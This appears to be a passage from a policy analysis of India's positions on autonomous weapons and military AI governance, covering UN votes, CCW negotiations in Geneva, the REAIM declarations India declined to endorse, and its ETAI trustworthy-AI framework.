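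India seems to have softened its own stance in 2024, when it abstained after voting against the 2023 resolution. Changes to the text cannot easily explain the shift, because the 2024 resolution added consultations in New York, the kind of parallel process India disliked. India's stated objections also stayed nearly the same. India may have been uncomfortable voting with Russia and Belarus against 164 states, though its diplomats have not said so.

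Voting for the 2025 resolution committed India to little. The resolution was not binding, the drafting stayed in Geneva under the consensus rule, and India avoided endorsing negotiations by abstaining on operative paragraph 3. But the 2023 resolution would not have committed India to much either, since it asked for little more than a report. The low level of commitment therefore helps to explain why India could support the 2025 resolution, but not why it had opposed the first one.

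In October 2026, 163 states supported that year's resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than in 2025, but the total does not show how India voted.

### Geneva in 2026

The expert group had until the end of 2026 to finish its elements of an instrument. India was still negotiating the rolling text's wording on lethality at the group's August session. The group agreed on its report in September, and India did not use its power under the consensus rule to block it.

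That same month Lex International, which promotes international law on emerging technologies, counted India among the main opponents of negotiations. Some of India's record supports this. India voted against the 2023 resolution as a whole, though the resolution asked for little more than a report, and it told the expert group in 2024 that much more work had to come before negotiations. In 2025 it was one of thirteen states that abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations. But "main opponent" is too strong, because five other states (Argentina, Belarus, Israel, Russia and the United States) voted against that paragraph, and India, unlike Russia and the United States, then voted for the resolution. India has delayed negotiations more than it has opposed them, though the effect may be similar for campaigners who want a treaty soon.

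The CCW's parties met in November for the Seventh Review Conference. They gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

The new mandate is stronger than both the one Gill worked under and the later mandate to formulate elements, because the group must now turn those elements into a draft. India did not block the new mandate, so it at least tolerated the change.

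The decision suits India well in one respect, because the conference continued the group's practice of not prejudging the nature of an instrument, a practice India had welcomed. A political declaration, which India favoured in 2023, and a protocol therefore both remain possible.

The decision suits India less well on definitions, because India wanted states to agree on them first and delegations were still arguing about them in August. Negotiators will probably have to settle the definition while drafting the rules, an approach Pakistan had defended. Because adoption requires consensus, India can still block the text if the definition covers weapons it wants to keep or if the draft becomes a treaty it does not want.

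## India and the voluntary declarations on military AI

Since 2023 governments have also written voluntary texts on military AI in general. Three came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and a fourth is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. India has endorsed none of them, although it argued for voluntary measures in the talks on autonomous weapons.

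The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen the debate beyond LAWS, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The four texts therefore cover intelligence, logistics, training and software that advises commanders, as well as weapons. They create no legal duties. Smaller groups of governments drew them up outside the UN. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to endorse a text but cannot stop others from adopting it, whereas India could block a text in Geneva.

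### Who endorsed what

| Text | Endorsers | India | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Nearly 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 | No | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | No | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | No |

According to the Carnegie Endowment, India endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the American declaration. Prasad (2024), in *AI in Warfare*, an article for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, adds that India did not endorse the Seoul text either and calls its approach "wait and watch". The official list of endorsers for A Coruña, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes Pakistan but not India.

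It is harder to establish whether India attended the summits. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported some 2,000 delegates at The Hague, and *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), reported more than 90 states at the ministerial roundtable in Seoul. Neither announcement mentions an Indian delegation or quotes an Indian speaker. Harjani and Liu's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 85 states attended the A Coruña summit. *Military AI and the urgency of guardrails* (2026), a news digest from the Indian exam-coaching company Vision IAS, describes India as "abstaining" from the pledge there, which is weak evidence that India attended.

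The American declaration lists ten measures, of which MP-IDSA highlights a responsible human chain of command, rigorous testing and senior approval for high-consequence systems. Endorsing states met in March 2024 and set up three working groups. Work stopped when the US administration changed in early 2025, according to a July 2026 commentary by Harjani for RSIS. India would therefore be joining a text that nobody is currently developing.

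### What India supports at the UN

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In its reply, *UNSG Submission*, India supported "collective global efforts to appropriately regulate" military AI, with much the same conditions as in its working paper on LAWS.

India voted for the follow-up resolution, 80/58, in November 2025. The First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States warned of a "global governance regime" that would centralize control over a critical technology.

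India abstained on the second preambular paragraph and the first operative paragraph. Its Permanent Mission explained in *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in armed conflict, including when armed forces use AI. This went further than its explanation of vote on LAWS that month, which objected only to the First Committee as the forum. Privacy International takes the opposing view in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), arguing that human rights law binds states in war as well as peace and covers the whole life of an AI system.

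The 2025 resolution also set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office convened the talks with the Netherlands and South Korea, and India was a co-sponsor, as NDTV reported. Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told the meeting that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". He also asked for equitable access to AI for developing countries and warned against rules that would entrench technological divides.

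Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri made similar commitments at the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the A Coruña summit. In his speech, published by the Permanent Mission of India as *Statement by India* (2026), he committed India to responsible military use of AI but did not mention REAIM. He also said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, although India had not supported a 2025 resolution urging nuclear-armed states to ensure this. Harjani and Liu note that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained.

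### Why India has not signed

The substance of the Call to Action should have been easy for India to accept. Its endorsers recognised that adopting AI too slowly "may result in a military disadvantage", invited states to write their own national frameworks, and pledged to keep humans responsible for decisions (REAIM, 2023). A few weeks later India told the Geneva group that it favoured a political declaration on LAWS, so it had no general objection to voluntary texts.

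India has not explained in its statements on military AI why it declined any of the four declarations. The closest it has come to an official reason is Singh's warning in June 2026 that a growing number of parallel initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rules. He said that efforts by smaller groups of states should "reinforce and enrich" the established multilateral processes, not replace them.

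This matches India's long-standing position on the CCW, but it is not conclusive. In the text published by REAIM (2026), the governments at A Coruña described REAIM in almost the same terms, as a platform "to complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the General Assembly, where India supported them. At the Hague summit, China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, but it still endorsed the Call to Action.

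India also accepts voluntary texts from outside the UN when it is the host. Its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, which 89 countries and international organisations endorsed. The text on the Ministry of External Affairs website refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". India could answer that the declaration concerns civilian AI, and that disarmament has long-standing UN bodies which a rival process might weaken.

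Human rights law is a more specific obstacle, at least for the latest summit. Endorsers of the Pathways to Action agreed to uphold applicable international law "including international humanitarian law and international human rights law". India had rejected human rights obligations in armed conflict only three months earlier. The word "applicable" arguably leaves room for India's view, but the paragraph would still have been awkward for a government that had just recorded its objection. However, India also declined to endorse the Call to Action, which refers only to international law in general, so human rights law cannot be the whole explanation.

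Analysts more often point to strategic autonomy, India's wish to keep its freedom of action and avoid commitments shaped by other powers. MP-IDSA explains India's arms control record this way. India rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as discriminatory but joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, perhaps because those bind all parties equally. The argument fits the voluntary texts poorly, because they neither forbid any weapon nor give any state a privileged status. India may have hesitated to sign a declaration led by Washington, but that is conjecture and would not explain why India refused a Dutch and Korean text that China had signed.

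Another inference is that India fears voluntary norms will become law. Indian officials have not said so about REAIM, but some evidence supports the inference. When the Hague summit closed, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, promised to keep pushing for "international agreements in this area". The summit also led to a Global Commission, which called in its 2025 report for a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The texts have also become more demanding: in 2023 endorsers mostly acknowledged risks and promised to share good practice, whereas the 2026 text calls for legal reviews, audit trails and incident reporting.

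The same history shows that governments can resist the pressure. They left the commission's nuclear proposal out of the Pathways to Action, and signing in 2023 did not oblige the United States or China to sign in 2026. India wants a binding treaty on outer space, and Misri said that voluntary norms "cannot substitute" for one. If India does fear that voluntary norms will harden into binding rules, that fear is specific to military AI.

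India may also have seen little to gain. Endorsement brings no technology and no assurance about what China or Pakistan will do, and India can announce the same principles by itself. This explanation is also an inference. It is plausible because it requires no hidden motive, but it does not explain why some 60 other governments, with no more to gain, endorsed the Call to Action.

The common factor in these cases may be India's control over the wording. In the Geneva group, India can block a text. In the General Assembly, it can support a resolution while abstaining on paragraphs it dislikes, and explain its position on the record. It also hosted the New Delhi summit. By contrast, the published list of REAIM endorsements gives only the countries' names. India has never cited control over the wording as its reason, but this explanation fits its record better than opposition to voluntary commitments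 does.

### The argument for joining

Prasad argues that India should join the rule-making while it can still shape the rules to suit its interests. She draws on the Indian strategist C. Raja Mohan and on India's experience with nuclear agreements, where it had to seek changes after others had settled the terms.

Comparing REAIM to the Non-Proliferation Treaty overstates the danger of waiting to join. Unlike the treaty, REAIM has no privileged category that could exclude India, and its Call to Action is open to anyone. Governments influence the contents of such documents during drafting and in regional consultations, like those before the second and third summits, rather than by signing the finished text.

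Harjani's July commentary for RSIS supports a better argument for taking part, though he does not address it to India. He points out that the UN exchange in June had not yet produced specific areas of agreement, while REAIM had. He thinks the summits suit technical questions that the General Assembly handles poorly, such as how to test military AI and how it affects commanders' decisions. If India wants its own testing methods to influence other countries, as its diplomats say it does, it would need to take part in these discussions.

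India can reply that REAIM is losing support and that the UN track may replace it. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says the June exchanges might grow into a single forum open to all states, but expects fragmented existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult. Such a forum would address India's complaint about fragmentation, but it does not exist yet, and Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani suggests that Kenya set up working groups and stop treating another declaration as the main goal. Working groups would let India contribute without endorsing language on human rights law.

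### India's framework for trustworthy AI

India's main domestic answer to these questions is a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), from the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the government's military research agency. India told the Secretary-General that it was still developing the framework. In February 2026 Misri said that India "has developed" it, and in June India held a side event in Geneva to present it.

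The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. For software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage, evaluators would presumably ask whether it works in dust or against camouflage, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether an operator can see why it flagged a particular truck. Fairness might mean checking that it does not mistake one community's vehicles for military ones more often than another's, and privacy would concern the personal data that developers and operators collect. MP-IDSA describes the framework as a risk-based model for assessing defence AI research and development, which would normally mean closer scrutiny for more dangerous systems.

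These principles overlap with REAIM's. India has written a national framework, as the Call to Action invited states to do, without endorsing the Call itself. But human control and compliance with the law of war are not among the five headings, though India affirms both in its diplomatic statements. The gap matters because a commander could use a reliable, secure and transparent targeting system for an unlawful attack.

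Little is public about how India uses the framework. In statements at the UN and the Conference on Disarmament, Indian officials have not said whether the armed forces must apply it before buying or deploying a system, who carries out the evaluations, or whether any system has failed one. Singh offered it as a contribution to international discussions, and other governments would need those details to judge how much it restrains India's forces.
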